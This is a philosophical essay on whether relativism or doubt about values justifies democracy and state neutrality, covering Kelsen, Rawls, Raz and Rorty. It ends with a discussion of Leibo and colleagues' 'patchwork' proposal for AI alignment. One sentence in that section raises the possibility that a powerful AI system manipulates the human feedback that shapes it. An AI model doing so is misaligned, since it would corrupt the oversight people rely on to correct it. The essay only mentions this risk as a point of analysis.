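An individual who becomes more tolerant can leave other people alone, but a legislature often can't. It must either permit or forbid assisted dying, and either decision binds people who disagree. Political theorists have therefore asked what doubt about values implies for an authority that must impose something. Hans Kelsen, a jurist who helped to draft Austria's constitution of 1920, thought such doubt supports democracy. Later liberal philosophers argued that the state should stay neutral about how to live, and most tried to make that argument without relying on relativism.

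### Kelsen's premises

In *What Is Justice?*, his farewell lecture at the University of California, Kelsen considered whether a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp, with no hope of escape, may kill himself. The answer depends on whether life or freedom matters more, and Kelsen thought that reason cannot settle this. He also thought that the great philosophers had not settled such questions. According to *Relativism and Leadership in Hans Kelsen’s Theory of Democracy* (2026), a chapter in a volume edited by Baume and Ragazzoni, Kelsen objected that Plato put the absolute good beyond rational knowledge, accessible only through mystical experience. He also objected that Aristotle defined each virtue as the midpoint between two vices but took his list of vices from the conventional morality of his time.

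Kelsen's case for democracy, drawn from this lecture and his long essay *Foundations of Democracy* (1955), goes roughly as follows:

- We can verify judgements of fact, but judgements of value rest on emotion and are valid only for the person who makes them.
- So nobody can show that one view of the common good is correct and its rivals mistaken.
- So nobody has the special knowledge that would entitle them to rule the rest, and people are equals as judges of value.
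- A society still needs binding decisions.
- Majority rule treats people and their convictions as equals, and leaves fewer people bound against their will than any other rule.
- The outvoted have made no mistake, so they must keep the rights that allow them to become a majority later.

The second and third steps resemble P1 and P2, and majority rule is the fair procedure that C calls for.

Kelsen was trying to block an argument that goes back to Plato. As Lagerspetz describes it in *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision*, the argument is that political decisions should promote the common good, that this good can be known, and that some people know more about it than others, so those people should decide, just as a captain steers the ship. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had answered that the citizens together are the best judges of the common good. Kelsen disliked this answer because it implies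 that anyone who loses a vote was wrong and ought to change their mind. He instead denied that there is a common good to know, which leaves the losers free to keep opposing the law.

He also wanted constitutional protection for minorities. Fundamental rights would protect their existence, and the most important decisions would need more than a simple majority, so the majority would have to bargain for some of the minority's votes. According to the 2026 chapter, one of his reasons was that the majority can never be certain it is right, and the dissenters may have been right instead. This is a good reason to protect them, but it appeals to uncertainty about the correct answer, so it makes sense only if there is one.

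### Does relativism justify democracy or only suit it?

Kelsen was inconsistent about how closely relativism and democracy are connected. In *The Essence and Value of Democracy* (1920, enlarged 1929), he wrote that the idea of democracy "presupposes relativism as its worldview". In a 1955 essay he denied any necessary logical connection and spoke of "congeniality". But *Compromised Truth* (Sferrazza Papa, 2023) quotes another remark from the same essay, that people do not always combine a political view with the philosophical system that "logically corresponds to it". This suggests that Kelsen still had a stronger connection than congeniality in mind.

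The claim that relativism is congenial to democracy is about history and psychology, like Westermarck's prediction. Kelsen's evidence included Plato, who believed in absolute values and wanted philosophers to rule, and the nineteenth-century Catholic Church, which opposed democracy under the slogan "authority, not the majority". But Hobbes, who famously defended an absolute sovereign, was an ethical relativist by the account of Oppenheim (1950) in *Relativism, Absolutism, and Democracy*, because he held that "good" and "evil" are names for our appetites and aversions. A few exceptions, Mussolini among them, don't refute a tendency, but even a well-established tendency would give a relativist no reason to support democracy.

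To justify democracy, relativism would have to do more, and Lagerspetz argues that it can't. He finds four different ideas under the word "relativism" in Kelsen's writings:

- Moral convictions merely express emotions or interests.
- All judgements, moral or not, rest on presuppositions that nobody can justify.
- All our judgements are fallible.
- The mind takes an active part in constructing what it knows.

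Only the claim about emotions contradicts Plato's assumption that some people know the common good better than others. Doctors and captains have authority because of ordinary, fallible knowledge, so the fallibility of political knowledge would not disqualify experts from ruling.

However, the claim about emotions undermines the case for democracy as well as the case against it. Kelsen insisted that we can derive an "ought" only from another "ought", so he needed a further premise to get from relativism to democracy. Lagerspetz words this premise as "If political convictions are relative or subjective, they ought to be treated as equals". It plays the same role as P4, and by Kelsen's account it also expresses an emotion.

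Democracy also imposes outlooks on people, which makes P4 an awkward premise for a democrat. If 60% of voters forbid assisted dying, they impose their outlook on the other 40%, and having more votes doesn't make an outlook more correct. Read strictly, P4 rules out this law and any other that somebody rejects, so it would support anarchy at least as well as majority rule.

Kelsen could escape this difficulty because he had another argument, which Lagerspetz considers much more promising. It starts from the value of freedom, understood as living under laws one agrees with. When a simple majority decides, fewer than half of the voters can lose. If a change in the law requires three-quarters of the votes, almost three-quarters of the voters may want the change and still have to live under the old law. Under a rule of unanimity, one person can keep the old law in force even if everyone else wants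 to change it.

The political scientist Douglas Rae later proved a related result. Suppose five people vote yes or no on a proposal, and all 32 combinations of votes are equally likely. If passing the proposal takes three votes, each person gets the outcome they voted for in 22 of the 32 cases. The number falls to 20 if it takes four votes, and to 17 if it takes all five.

This argument openly assumes that freedom is valuable and that everyone's freedom counts equally. Realists and relativists can both accept it on those terms. Lagerspetz thinks its serious weakness is the problem of permanent minorities. A small religious group that faces the same hostile majority on every issue may be unfree for generations. Its situation differs from that of Rae's voters, for whom every combination of votes is equally likely.

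Kelsen said his choice of relativism was personal. He was a scientist, and he believed that science needs the freedom and tolerance that relativism allows. But Oppenheim quotes the philosopher Richard McKeon's observation that seventeenth-century scientific academies found enough room for free discussion under both despotic and democratic governments.

### The natural-law critics

Several Christian thinkers drew the opposite lesson from the rise of Nazism. Emil Brunner, a Swiss Protestant theologian, argued in 1943 that nineteenth-century jurists had prepared the way for totalitarian rule by treating every view of justice as relative. He reasoned that if no standard is higher than the law, the law is whatever the rulers want. Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant, and Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, also blamed a secular outlook without absolute values. Kelsen replied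 to all three in *Foundations of Democracy*.

Kelsen's reply to Brunner identified a real danger. Brunner had written that representatives should decide what is right, not what their electors want. Lagi (2019), in *Against Natural Law*, recounts that Kelsen compared this with the Soviet doctrine that true democracy is government for the good of the people rather than government by them. But the danger comes from letting rulers override voters because they think they know better. Someone can believe in a moral truth without believing that rulers have privileged access to it, or that knowing it would entitle them to rule. They may even believe that, as a matter of moral truth, every adult should have an equal vote.

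Gibbs (2024) explains in *The Foundations of Constitutional Democracy* that, for the Catholic philosopher Yves Simon, political power belongs originally to the community, which transfers it to its rulers and may take it back from a despot. Elections give people an orderly way to exercise that right.

Niebuhr accepted that human statements of natural law are always open to revision, because people are limited and sinful. He thought the resulting humility connected religion with democratic tolerance. Kelsen objected that a natural law people must keep revising is relative, and that Niebuhr had therefore become a relativist without admitting it. Kelsen's objection confuses a standard with people's attempts to state it. A surveyor who keeps correcting a map need not think that the coastline depends on the map. Niebuhr's position shows that a realist can reach tolerance through humility.

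Maritain thought that people know the natural law more through shared inclinations than through concepts, and that their rules and customs express it in very different ways. He believed that Christianity had deepened this knowledge and so helped democracy to develop. "Bourgeois" democracy, in his view, had cut itself off from God and so prepared the way for totalitarianism. Kelsen replied that Maritain had confused what makes democracy effective with what democracy essentially is. Gibbs, who favours the natural-law side, points out that this reply also damages Kelsen's own case, because if democracy is essentially a procedure, relativism is no more part of its essence than Christianity is. Kelsen also attributed Nazism's rise to economic and political facts rather than to ideas, but if ideas matter so little, relativism can't have done much to protect democracy.

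Kelsen openly acknowledged the risk in his position. He ended his 1929 book with the trial of Jesus, at which Pontius Pilate asks "What is truth?" and, since he has no answer, lets the crowd decide. The crowd chooses to free the robber Barabbas instead of Jesus. Kelsen allowed believers to use this story against democracy, but only if they are as sure of their political truth as Jesus was of his. Many natural law theorists would admit that they are not. They can support elections because of that uncertainty and still say that the crowd was wrong, whereas a relativist can say so only from a standpoint that the crowd didn't share.

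### Invernizzi Accetti's defence

The political theorist Carlo Invernizzi Accetti revived Kelsen's argument in a 2015 book. In *Relativism and Religion*, an introduction to the book published by The Immanent Frame, he traces the religious campaign against relativism to an 1884 encyclical, issued when the Catholic Church opposed liberalism and democracy altogether. More recent popes have defended democracy but claim that it needs absolute values to survive. Invernizzi Accetti answers that relativism is a sufficient foundation for democracy.

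He defines relativism as the metaethical view that the truth of every moral judgement depends on premises that nobody can establish absolutely. He applies this to relativism itself and sees no contradiction in doing so. His main argument is that if I have no ground for thinking my idea of what is right is absolutely superior to yours, I have no valid ground for imposing it on you. He says this is the same as saying that I must respect what you hold to be true "for what concerns you", and democracy turns this respect into a political system.

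But lacking a reason to impose a view is different from having a reason not to impose it. Invernizzi Accetti could close this gap by adding a premise that many liberals accept, that interference always needs a justification while leaving people alone does not. The phrase "for what concerns you" also greatly limits the conclusion, because most laws concern more than one person and people often disagree about whom a practice concerns. For example, opponents of assisted dying who worry about pressure on disabled patients deny that it concerns only the patient who asks for it.

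Gibbs objects that anyone who uses relativism to recommend democracy is either making a universal moral claim, which relativism rules out, or expressing a personal preference. Williams found much the same difficulty in vulgar relativism.

Invernizzi Accetti's historical argument is more successful. He points out that the Nazis and Communists claimed to possess absolute truths, about race in one case and history in the other, so it is implausible to blame their victories on relativism. This is a good answer to Brunner. It doesn't show that relativism protects democracy, and Invernizzi Accetti concedes that whether a democracy survives depends on the balance of power between its friends and its enemies. (Kelsen thought that a democracy should not suppress even anti-democratic ideas if people expressed them peacefully.)

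### Neutrality of aim, justification and effect

Majority rule lets a majority impose its idea of a good life on everyone. Liberal neutrality would prevent this. It applies to conceptions of the good, or views about what makes a life worthwhile, but not to justice, which concerns what people owe one another. Perfectionists oppose neutrality and hold that the state may promote good ways of living even if people disagree about which ways are good.

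A state can be neutral in at least three respects:

- Neutrality of aim: the state does not set out to promote one conception of the good over others.
- Neutrality of justification: the state does not justify what it does by claiming that one conception is better than others.
- Neutrality of effect: the state's actions do not make some conceptions more successful than others.

Suppose a government promotes one religion only because its ministers believe that a shared faith will prevent a civil war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* uses an example like this to show that a policy can be neutral in one sense but not in another. The policy has a neutral justification, since people of every faith have reason to want peace. But its aim isn't neutral, because the ministers are trying to get people to adopt one faith rather than another,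 and if they succeed, its effect won't be neutral either. Freedom of worship can be neutral in both aim and justification but not in effect, since a church that used to rely on compulsion will lose members to one that didn't.

Few defenders of neutrality require neutrality of effect, because almost any law makes some ways of life easier than others. Many prefer to test justifications rather than aims, because officials may have several motives and can hide them, but have to state their justifications in public. On this test, a legislature may forbid assisted dying to protect disabled patients from pressure, but not because suffering brings people closer to God. The two laws could have the same wording and effects. A dishonest legislature could offer the neutral reason and act on the religious one, so some philosophers want to test both aims and justifications.

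### Barry's appeal to doubt

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opposition to perfectionism often stems from the belief that no way of living is objectively better than another. But the most influential critics of perfectionism do not argue from that belief. Brian Barry came closest, though his scepticism was about knowledge. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he argued that nobody can be certain enough of a conception of the good to justify imposing it on people who reject it.

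Barry's evidence was that people with different conceptions of the good have long failed to persuade one another. A religious experience may convince the believer who has it, but she can't give it to anyone else, and other believers report experiences that support incompatible doctrines. Barry thought that someone who recognises this should become less certain. He combined this doubt with the moral idea that just principles are those nobody seeking agreement on fair terms could reasonably reject. Someone asked to live under another person's conception of the good can reasonably reject it, because it is too doubtful to override their own.

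Barry applied this argument mainly to constitutions. Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity*, a review of the book, explains that he would not let a constitution privilege one conception of the good but would let citizens vote according to their own. So he might have accepted a vote to subsidise opera because citizens thought it wonderful, as long as the voting rules favoured nobody's tastes.

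Barry argues from uncertainty, not from P1, and allows that one conception of the good may well be correct. P1 can't replace uncertainty as his premise, because it gives an anti-realist no reason to become less sure of her values.

The argument also depends on a moral judgement about how certain people must be before they impose a belief on others. Governments often act on uncertain beliefs, and most people would approve of closing a beach because of a 10% chance that the water is toxic. Someone who thinks that a practice endangers souls may likewise believe that a small probability justifies a ban. Barry can reply that people agree that poisoning is harmful, while the ban on the practice rests on a doctrine the other side rejects. But this reply relies on the idea that we owe people reasons they can accept, not on doubt alone.

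### The asymmetry objection

Perfectionists have a powerful objection to this approach. People disagree about justice as persistently as they disagree about the good life. They have argued for centuries about taxation, punishment and the moral status of a fetus without persuading one another. If the state may not impose a conception of the good because people doubt or disagree about it, then it should not impose a conception of justice either. But then it could not collect taxes, protect property or even impose neutrality, which is itself part of a contested view of justice. Philosophers call this the asymmetry objection, because the neutralist treats justice and the good differently for no apparent reason.

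Jonathan Quong replied in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that reasonable disagreements about justice differ in structure from disagreements about the good life. In what he calls justificatory disagreements, the two sides share basic premises but draw different conclusions from them. In foundational disagreements, they share no premises that could settle the matter. Two citizens who disagree about inheritance tax may both believe that citizens are free and equal and that society should be fair, but differ over whether fairness permits large inheritances. The state can side with one and still give the other a kind of reason he accepts. A monk and a hedonist who disagree about the value of pleasure may have no such common ground. In that case, a state that sides with the monk can give the hedonist only reasons of a kind he does not accept.

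Quong's reply helps philosophers who think the state owes its citizens reasons they can accept. It doesn't help Barry, because people can share all their premises and still have no right to be certain of their conclusions. Two doctors with the same training and the same scans may disagree about a tumour, and both should be unsure.

The reply also depends partly on how Quong defines reasonable people. He counts people as reasonable only if they accept that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. People who accept this naturally share premises when they disagree about justice. Someone who believes that God has set some people above others does not accept it, and the state imposes justice on that person without offering a reason they recognise. Some disputes about the good also start from shared premises. Two members of the same church may agree about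 the purpose of life but disagree about whether a contemplative life serves it better than an active one. Quong can say that the state serves all its citizens and cannot count on them to share such premises, which seems right in a diverse society but less so in a small and devout one.

### Neutrality without scepticism

John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), explained why thoughtful people disagree without saying that any of their views are doubtful. He listed what he called the burdens of judgement:

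- The evidence is complex and points in different directions.
- People who agree about which considerations are relevant may give them different weights.
- Our concepts are vague, so we have to interpret them in hard cases.
- Our whole experience of life affects how we assess evidence and weigh values, and no two people have the same experience.
- There are often different kinds of moral consideration on both sides of a question.
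- No society can make room for every value, so it has to choose among them.

On this account, a nurse who has watched patients die in pain and a nurse who has watched relatives pressure patients may reach opposite views of assisted dying without either being careless or dishonest. Rawls insisted that people can accept the burdens of judgement without doubting their own beliefs. A Catholic can be sure that her religion is true, admit that a reasonable person could fail to see that, and conclude that using the state to enforce her religion would be unreasonable.

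The conclusion follows only if she also wants to live with others on terms they could reasonably accept. Rawls made this willingness part of what it means to be reasonable, along with accepting the burdens of judgement. "Reasonable" in his sense therefore includes a moral commitment as well as a claim about how people think, and even that claim is controversial. Leif Wenar pointed out in 1995 that many religious traditions teach that their central truths are plain to anyone with an open heart, so their followers would attribute disbelief to pride or sin, not to complex evidence.

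Charles Larmore puts the moral premise first. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he holds that what is distinctive about persons is that they can think and act on the basis of reasons. To respect people is to engage this capacity, so political principles that we back with force should be as justifiable to them as they are to us. Citizens who disagree about the good can meet this standard only if they set their disputed views aside and argue from common ground. (Larmore's principle is about force. It applies to an AI company's assistant only if the assistant really does impose something on its users, as P3 asserts.)

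Perfectionists answer that one can respect a person without deferring to that person's opinions. A government that promotes a sound ideal and honestly explains why it is sound engages its citizens' ability to reason, perhaps more than a government that avoids the subject. Martha Nussbaum replies that people's doctrines are so central to their search for meaning that a state that denigrates a doctrine treats its followers as less worthy. This is plausible for religion but less so for a taste in architecture, since few people would feel insulted if the state subsidised a style they disliked.

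The encyclopedia also raises a problem about which views deserve this respect. If the state has to respect only views that people have tested carefully against the evidence, many popular ways of life won't qualify, and the state is free to discourage them. If it has to respect every view that someone has reached in the search for meaning, even astrology qualifies, and neutrality covers nearly everything. But then it is hard to claim that we respect people for their ability to respond to reasons.

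Thomas Nagel first defended neutrality through a theory of legitimacy that included a claim about knowledge. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (1987), he argued that using state power requires a higher standard of justification than holding a belief. I may be entitled to my faith. But when I look at it from outside, as one citizen's belief among others, I can't appeal to its truth without appealing again to the fact that I believe it. To use force, I would need grounds I could share with other people, so that they had what I have and could judge for themselves.

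Nagel later gave up this claim about knowledge. In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), he relied instead on the Kantian idea that it is wrong to force people to serve an end they have no adequate reason to share. He still defended toleration, but now rested it openly on a moral principle.

### Raz on truth and on neutrality

Joseph Raz criticised both Rawls and Nagel in his 1990 article *Facing Diversity*. Rawls did not want to claim that his principles of justice were true, since that would draw him into the disputes he was trying to avoid. He offered them as principles that people with different philosophies could all support and that would keep a diverse society stable. Raz replied that anyone who recommends a theory of justice recommends it as the right one, and so as true or valid. If the reason for adopting the theory is that it secures stability and consensus, its defender must believe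 that these really are worth securing. Rawls's argument therefore depends on the truth of that belief, even if he does not say that it is true.

Raz argued against Nagel that looking at a belief from outside does not turn it into a mere belief. If I have good evidence that a bridge is unsafe, the evidence is just as good when I view my belief impersonally. If my evidence for my faith is poor, I should doubt the faith in private as well as in politics. On this view, if I may hold a belief but must not act on it politically, the reason has to come from morality and not from limits on what I can know.

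Raz's point applies to relativists as well as realists. Someone who recommends neutrality while denying that it is true still has to endorse it as better than the alternatives. If they endorse it only as their own value, they are not neutral about that value.

Raz also opposed neutrality itself. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that strict neutrality would threaten "many cherished aspects of our culture". For example, he argued that people cannot practise monogamy, assuming it is valuable, without a culture that recognises and supports it. A state that refused to support any form of marriage might leave people with fewer worthwhile choices. Raz also thought that some ways of life are worthless and demeaning, and that the state should try to curtail them.

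Raz was nevertheless a liberal and a pluralist about values, who believed that there are many good but incompatible ways to live and that people should be able to choose between them. Because coercion invades people's autonomy, he thought the state should generally use it only to prevent harm, and should influence other choices through measures such as subsidies and taxes. On this view, the state could campaign against gambling but would not imprison gamblers. Raz therefore supported a good deal of tolerance while rejecting both neutrality and scepticism.

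Steven Wall has shown that a perfectionist can accept a limited form of neutrality. On this view, if reason cannot rank two ideals of the good and both have followers in a society, the state should not favour either. This principle resembles the step from P1 to C, but it starts from the realist claim that both ideals are good. It does not protect ideals that are worse than others.

### Whether neutrality can have a neutral basis

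According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, Larmore thought that John Stuart Mill's political principles were neutral between ways of life but that Mill's justification for them was not. Mill defended liberty by appealing to the value of individuality, which many people reject. Larmore and Rawls wanted both the principles and their justification to be neutral.

None of the arguments in this section fully achieves that. Barry's argument depends on a judgement about how certain we must be before we impose anything, and Rawls's depends on people wanting fair terms more than victory. Larmore, one of the leading defenders of neutrality, later accepted that respect for persons cannot depend on what citizens agree to, because it explains why their agreement matters. He holds that it binds us independently of our will, which contradicts P1, so his defence of neutrality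 rests on a kind of moral realism.

Peace is probably the least controversial basis for neutrality. Kelsen, answering Niebuhr, said that governments tolerate other religions because they want to keep the peace, and people with very different outlooks share that reason. But the reason lasts only while each side fears losing a fight, and someone who thinks salvation matters more than peace will not accept it even then. Neutrality based on peace is also a bargain, so a group too weak to cause trouble may get nothing from it.

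Neutrality is therefore a contested first-order value, though it is much less contested in some societies than in others. That is no reason to give it up, since every alternative is contested too. But its defenders can't present it as what remains once everyone's values are set aside. A theocrat can understand P1 and still want the state to enforce her religion without making a mistake in metaethics. She disagrees with liberals about what people owe one another, and liberals have to answer her on that question.

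## Tolerance without foundations: Rorty and the patchwork view of AI

Richard Rorty, an American philosopher who died in 2007, thought that a liberal answering a theocrat may find no premise they both accept, and that liberals can manage without one. He was a pragmatist, who judged ways of speaking by how useful they are for particular purposes, not by how well they mirror reality. He did not derive tolerance from scepticism about values, or from anything else. Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have since built an account of AI around his picture of moral progress.

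### The liberal ironist

Rorty's ideal citizen, in his 1989 book *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity*, is the "liberal ironist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001) explains that he followed the political theorist Judith Shklar in defining liberals as people who think that cruelty is the worst thing we do. What makes someone an ironist is her attitude to her "final vocabulary", the words she falls back on when she has to justify how she lives. Wikipedia's *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* quotes the book's three conditions, which are roughly these:

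- She has radical and continuing doubts about her final vocabulary, because other people's vocabularies have impressed her.
- She realises that arguments phrased in her own vocabulary can neither support these doubts nor remove them.
- She does not think that her vocabulary is closer to reality than anyone else's.

A liberal ironist hates cruelty and believes she does so because of when and where she grew up. In *Trotsky and the Wild Orchids*, Rorty (1992) wrote that our sense of obligation to people in pain has no basis except the gradual historical spread of the idea that pain matters whatever the sufferer's family, religion or nation. He described decent liberals, himself included, as "just luckier, not more insightful" than the bullies they oppose.

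This sounds like P1, but Rorty would have objected to the wording. He thought relativists and subjectivists still rely on a general distinction between the subjective and the objective, which he wanted to drop. He also rejected P2 in its moral sense. He firmly believed that his own moral view was much better than any competing one, and he denied that liberals are no better than Nazis.

The 1992 essay also explains Rorty's division between private and public life. As a boy he learned from his socialist parents that the point of being human was to fight injustice. He also loved the wild orchids of north-west New Jersey, and worried that Trotsky would not have approved. He went to university hoping to find a philosophy that would unite the two, and decided decades later that the hope was a mistake. In his view, what matters most to a person may never matter to most other people, and that is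 no reason to be ashamed of it or to make it the basis of everyone's obligations. He was distinguishing two purposes that a vocabulary can serve, creating oneself and living justly with others, and he denied that any theory has to combine them. According to the encyclopedia, this should not be read as a claim that some parts of life are exempt from moral criticism.

Citizens can share a democracy without agreeing on philosophy if they can keep their deepest convictions separate from their politics. Rorty (1986), in *La primacía de la democracia frente a la filosofía*, the Spanish translation of an essay on the priority of democracy over philosophy, began with Thomas Jefferson's remark that it does him no injury if his neighbour says there are twenty gods or none. Jefferson still assumed that people have a moral faculty in common. Rorty dropped this assumption and thought that when we recognise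 an obligation to others, all we share is an ability to sympathise with their pain. In *Democracy and philosophy*, a lecture he gave in Tehran in 2004, he said that differences between political movements had reflected philosophical differences during the Enlightenment, but that in the modern West politics leads and philosophy "tags along behind". IAI's *Why giving up Truth could save democracy* quotes his comparison of philosophy to a ladder that Western political thought climbed and then shoved aside.

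The is-ought objection doesn't apply here, because Hume's principle is about deductions and the liberal ironist doesn't make one. She holds a moral conviction, that cruelty is the worst thing we do, and a view about where that conviction came from, but she doesn't infer one from the other.

Rorty did connect the two in another way. He wrote that realising how many grand visions of life there have been, and how little argument can do to help us choose among them, gives people a sense of finitude and makes them more tolerant. Like Westermarck's, this is a prediction about people, and the same kind of evidence bears on it. The rest of Rorty's position doesn't depend on this prediction. He could still have hated cruelty if reading widely turned out to make people less tolerant, although he would have lost an argument for reading.

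### The ironist who isn't a liberal

Rorty's three conditions for being an ironist do not rule out cruelty. A man who enjoys humiliating people could doubt his vocabulary, admit that no argument would settle the doubts, and claim no special contact with reality. Rorty's position gives him no reason to change. Mussolini's remark that all ideologies are fictions comes close to the third condition. The theologian Richard Neuhaus, whom Rorty quotes, complained that the ironist's vocabulary cannot be used to contend with the enemies of democracy or to pass on the reasons for democracy to the next generation.

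Rorty accepted that he had no argument that would move a committed Nazi, but he thought nobody else had one either. He wrote that he and an experienced Nazi philosopher would each think the other was begging all the crucial questions, because there is no neutral ground on which to meet. His teachers at the University of Chicago in the 1940s had insisted that only something eternal and absolute could answer the Nazis, and he spent years looking for it. He found that every philosopher could trace his views back to first principles that his opponents rejected.

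A realist can answer that persuading a Nazi and being right about Nazism are different things. The realist may fail to persuade him, but can still say that he has missed a truth that is there to be seen. Rorty can sincerely say that the Nazi is wrong, but not that he has missed such a truth. I think Rorty loses less by this than his critics suggest, since a truth the Nazi will never acknowledge doesn't protect anybody from him. But it does mean that Rorty's tolerance has the same limit as P4 when an anti-realist holds it, because it binds only people who already care about cruelty. Rorty admitted this, which defenders of the tolerance argument often don't.

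His critics also doubted that liberals can argue among themselves if all they can say is "this is how we do things". Richard Bernstein, a fellow pragmatist, called Rorty's views little more than an apology for old-fashioned Cold War liberalism in postmodern dress. In a 1987 critique he objected that Rorty's "we" hides deep disagreements among liberals about what their own practices require. For example, people who agree that cruelty is the worst thing we do may still disagree about assisted dying. Its supporters think it cruel to make a dying patient go on suffering, and some of its opponents think it cruel to let disabled patients feel that they are a burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from Cheryl Misak, that by abandoning objectivity Rorty also gave up the ability to criticise norms.

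Rorty answered that we criticise a practice by describing it differently and comparing it with alternatives. He assigned much of this work to novelists and journalists, who can make readers notice suffering they had overlooked. One of his examples is Harriet Beecher Stowe, who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. American slaveholders could truthfully say that slavery was how they did things, but Stowe got many of their fellow citizens to see what it did to people. *Richard Rorty and the demands of liberalism* argues that a liberal community, as he understood it, can last only if its citizens are curious enough to find out about the cruelty and humiliation that others have endured. For assisted dying, this would mean listening to the patients on both sides before deciding whose description of cruelty fits. This is sensible advice, but the two sides may still disagree as much as before.

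Nancy Fraser, a feminist political theorist, attacked Rorty's division between public and private in an essay of the late 1980s. Feminists had worked to show that housework and violence in the home are political matters, and she thought the division pushed this kind of radical thinking back into private life. According to the encyclopedia, though, the division was always porous, since Rorty believed that societies progress partly because private vocabularies become public. In his later essay "Feminism and Pragmatism", he gave feminist thinkers such as Catharine MacKinnon a public role, as people whose new descriptions can reduce suffering, which looks like a substantial concession to Fraser.

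Norman Geras, a British political theorist, tested one of Rorty's factual claims in a 1995 book. Rorty had suggested that people who hid Jews from the Nazis probably thought of them as fellow Milanese or fellow parents more than as fellow human beings. Geras read rescuers' testimony and found that many cited common humanity, the reason Rorty had played down. This is good evidence that appeals to common humanity can move people, but weaker evidence that such appeals need a philosophical foundation, because a rescuer who says "they were human beings" may just have a very wide sense of who counts as one of us.

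Rorty also admitted that this sense can shrink. He thought that people's loyalty to strangers weakens or vanishes when they have to choose between feeding strangers and feeding their own families, and he feared that tolerance in America might last only while average incomes kept rising. Critics could fairly call this a precarious basis for tolerance, though believing in objective values has not reliably kept people tolerant in hard times either.

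### The quilt and the missing axiom

*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) opens with Rorty's remark that pragmatists see moral progress as more like sewing together a large, many-coloured quilt than like getting a clearer view of "something true and deep". Leibo and colleagues think that much work on AI alignment aims at the clearer view. They trace this to an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that under ideal conditions, with ample time, information and reasoning ability and no bias or coercion, rational agents would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

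Leibo and colleagues call the convergence axiom optional, by analogy with geometry. Euclid's axiom about parallel lines gives the geometry of a flat plane. Assuming instead that such lines converge gives the equally consistent geometry of surfaces like a sphere, and assuming that they diverge gives hyperbolic geometry. They suspect that the convergence axiom is likewise independent of the rest of AI safety and ethics, so that one could build a coherent theory without it.

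Mathematicians proved that the parallel axiom is independent of the others, but the independence of the convergence axiom is only suspected. Even if the suspicion is correct, we can't learn from consistency alone which theory fits the world, just as a surveyor can't learn from the existence of two geometries whether the ground is flat. Leibo and colleagues seem to accept this, since they want researchers to study convergence empirically. They also argue that many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This is some reason to doubt convergence, but a limited one, because nobody has argued under the ideal conditions that the axiom describes.

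Rejecting the axiom doesn't commit anyone to P1, since realists can also expect moral disagreement to last. The paper does lean towards anti-realism. It describes morality as a contingent human construction rather than a reflection of an independent reality, and it cites John Mackie, the error theorist, when it suggests that the "single true vision" may be a philosophical artifact. But its practical argument hardly relies on this. Even if one moral outlook were correct, people who kept disagreeing about it would still need ways of living together, and an AI system that ignored their differences would still provoke resistance.

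At times Leibo and colleagues go further than this argument requires. They reject the distinction between fact and opinion "in important ways", because what counts as good evidence also depends on norms that vary between cultures. Yet they support this with research on how culture evolves, and later separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. Rorty faced the same difficulty, and responded by no longer claiming to know about such matters and instead suggesting what we should try. The paper is more convincing if we read it as making suggestions too.

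### Four design principles

On the patchwork view, societies hold together because of "social technologies" such as conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Members of opposing parties can pass a law together without coming to share values, if they all follow the legislature's rules. People may go along with these arrangements because they consider them legitimate, because they benefit, because the state compels them, or out of habit.

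An AI system that fits into a society like this needs a sense of what is appropriate in each setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedians and unacceptable from one that gives technical support. A system that can't tell whether its user is in a quiet library or a lively casino has to behave as if everyone were in the library, and Leibo and colleagues blame this for the blandness of much AI writing. They propose four design principles:

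- Contextual grounding: the system gets information about its situation, such as the region, the user's social role and local customs.
- Community customisation: communities shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: the system keeps learning what is appropriate from approval and disapproval, as people do.
- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have authority over some of the decisions, with no single centre in charge.

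All of this can run on one general model, whose provider keeps some basic safety guardrails while others adapt it. A Catholic hospital could then have an assistant that declines to help arrange an assisted death, and a secular hospice in the same city could have one that explains the procedure. Neither assistant would be neutral. Any neutrality would come from different communities controlling different parts of the arrangement, so the proposal relies more on procedural than behavioural pluralism. The arrangement does little for a patient at the Catholic hospital who wants an assisted death, unless she can easily use another assistant.

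The principles have drawbacks that the paper partly acknowledges. A system can learn about its user's circumstances only by collecting personal data, so contextual grounding needs strong privacy protections. Continual adaptation depends on people's feedback staying honest and effective, but a powerful AI system might manipulate it. Leibo and colleagues propose decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when something tries to manipulate them. Such mechanisms would solve the problem, but the paper gives no method for building them.

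### Whether peaceful coexistence is a value like any other

Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". They say that coexistence often relies on widely held procedural norms and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. But they add that these norms are themselves "socially constructed and historically contingent", and that people defend them pragmatically within particular political systems, such as liberal democracy. The norms that hold the patchwork together are therefore as much a product of history as the differing values within it. This position is consistent, and Rorty would have said the same. It also means that Leibo and colleagues cannot point to anything that someone who rejects the norms of coexistence has overlooked.

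*Societal and technological progress* answers the charge of relativism by arguing that researchers can rigorously study how societies manage conflict, whatever those societies value. Such research can show which means work, for example that independent courts reduce violence, but it can't show that reducing violence matters more than saving souls. The paper substitutes the question "How can we live together?", which it calls more fundamental, for the question of how to align AI with human values. But anyone who asks this already wants to live together, and not everyone does. The paper cites research showing that many cultures put sacred values above survival. The preference for peaceful coexistence is therefore a first-order value, though a very widely shared one.

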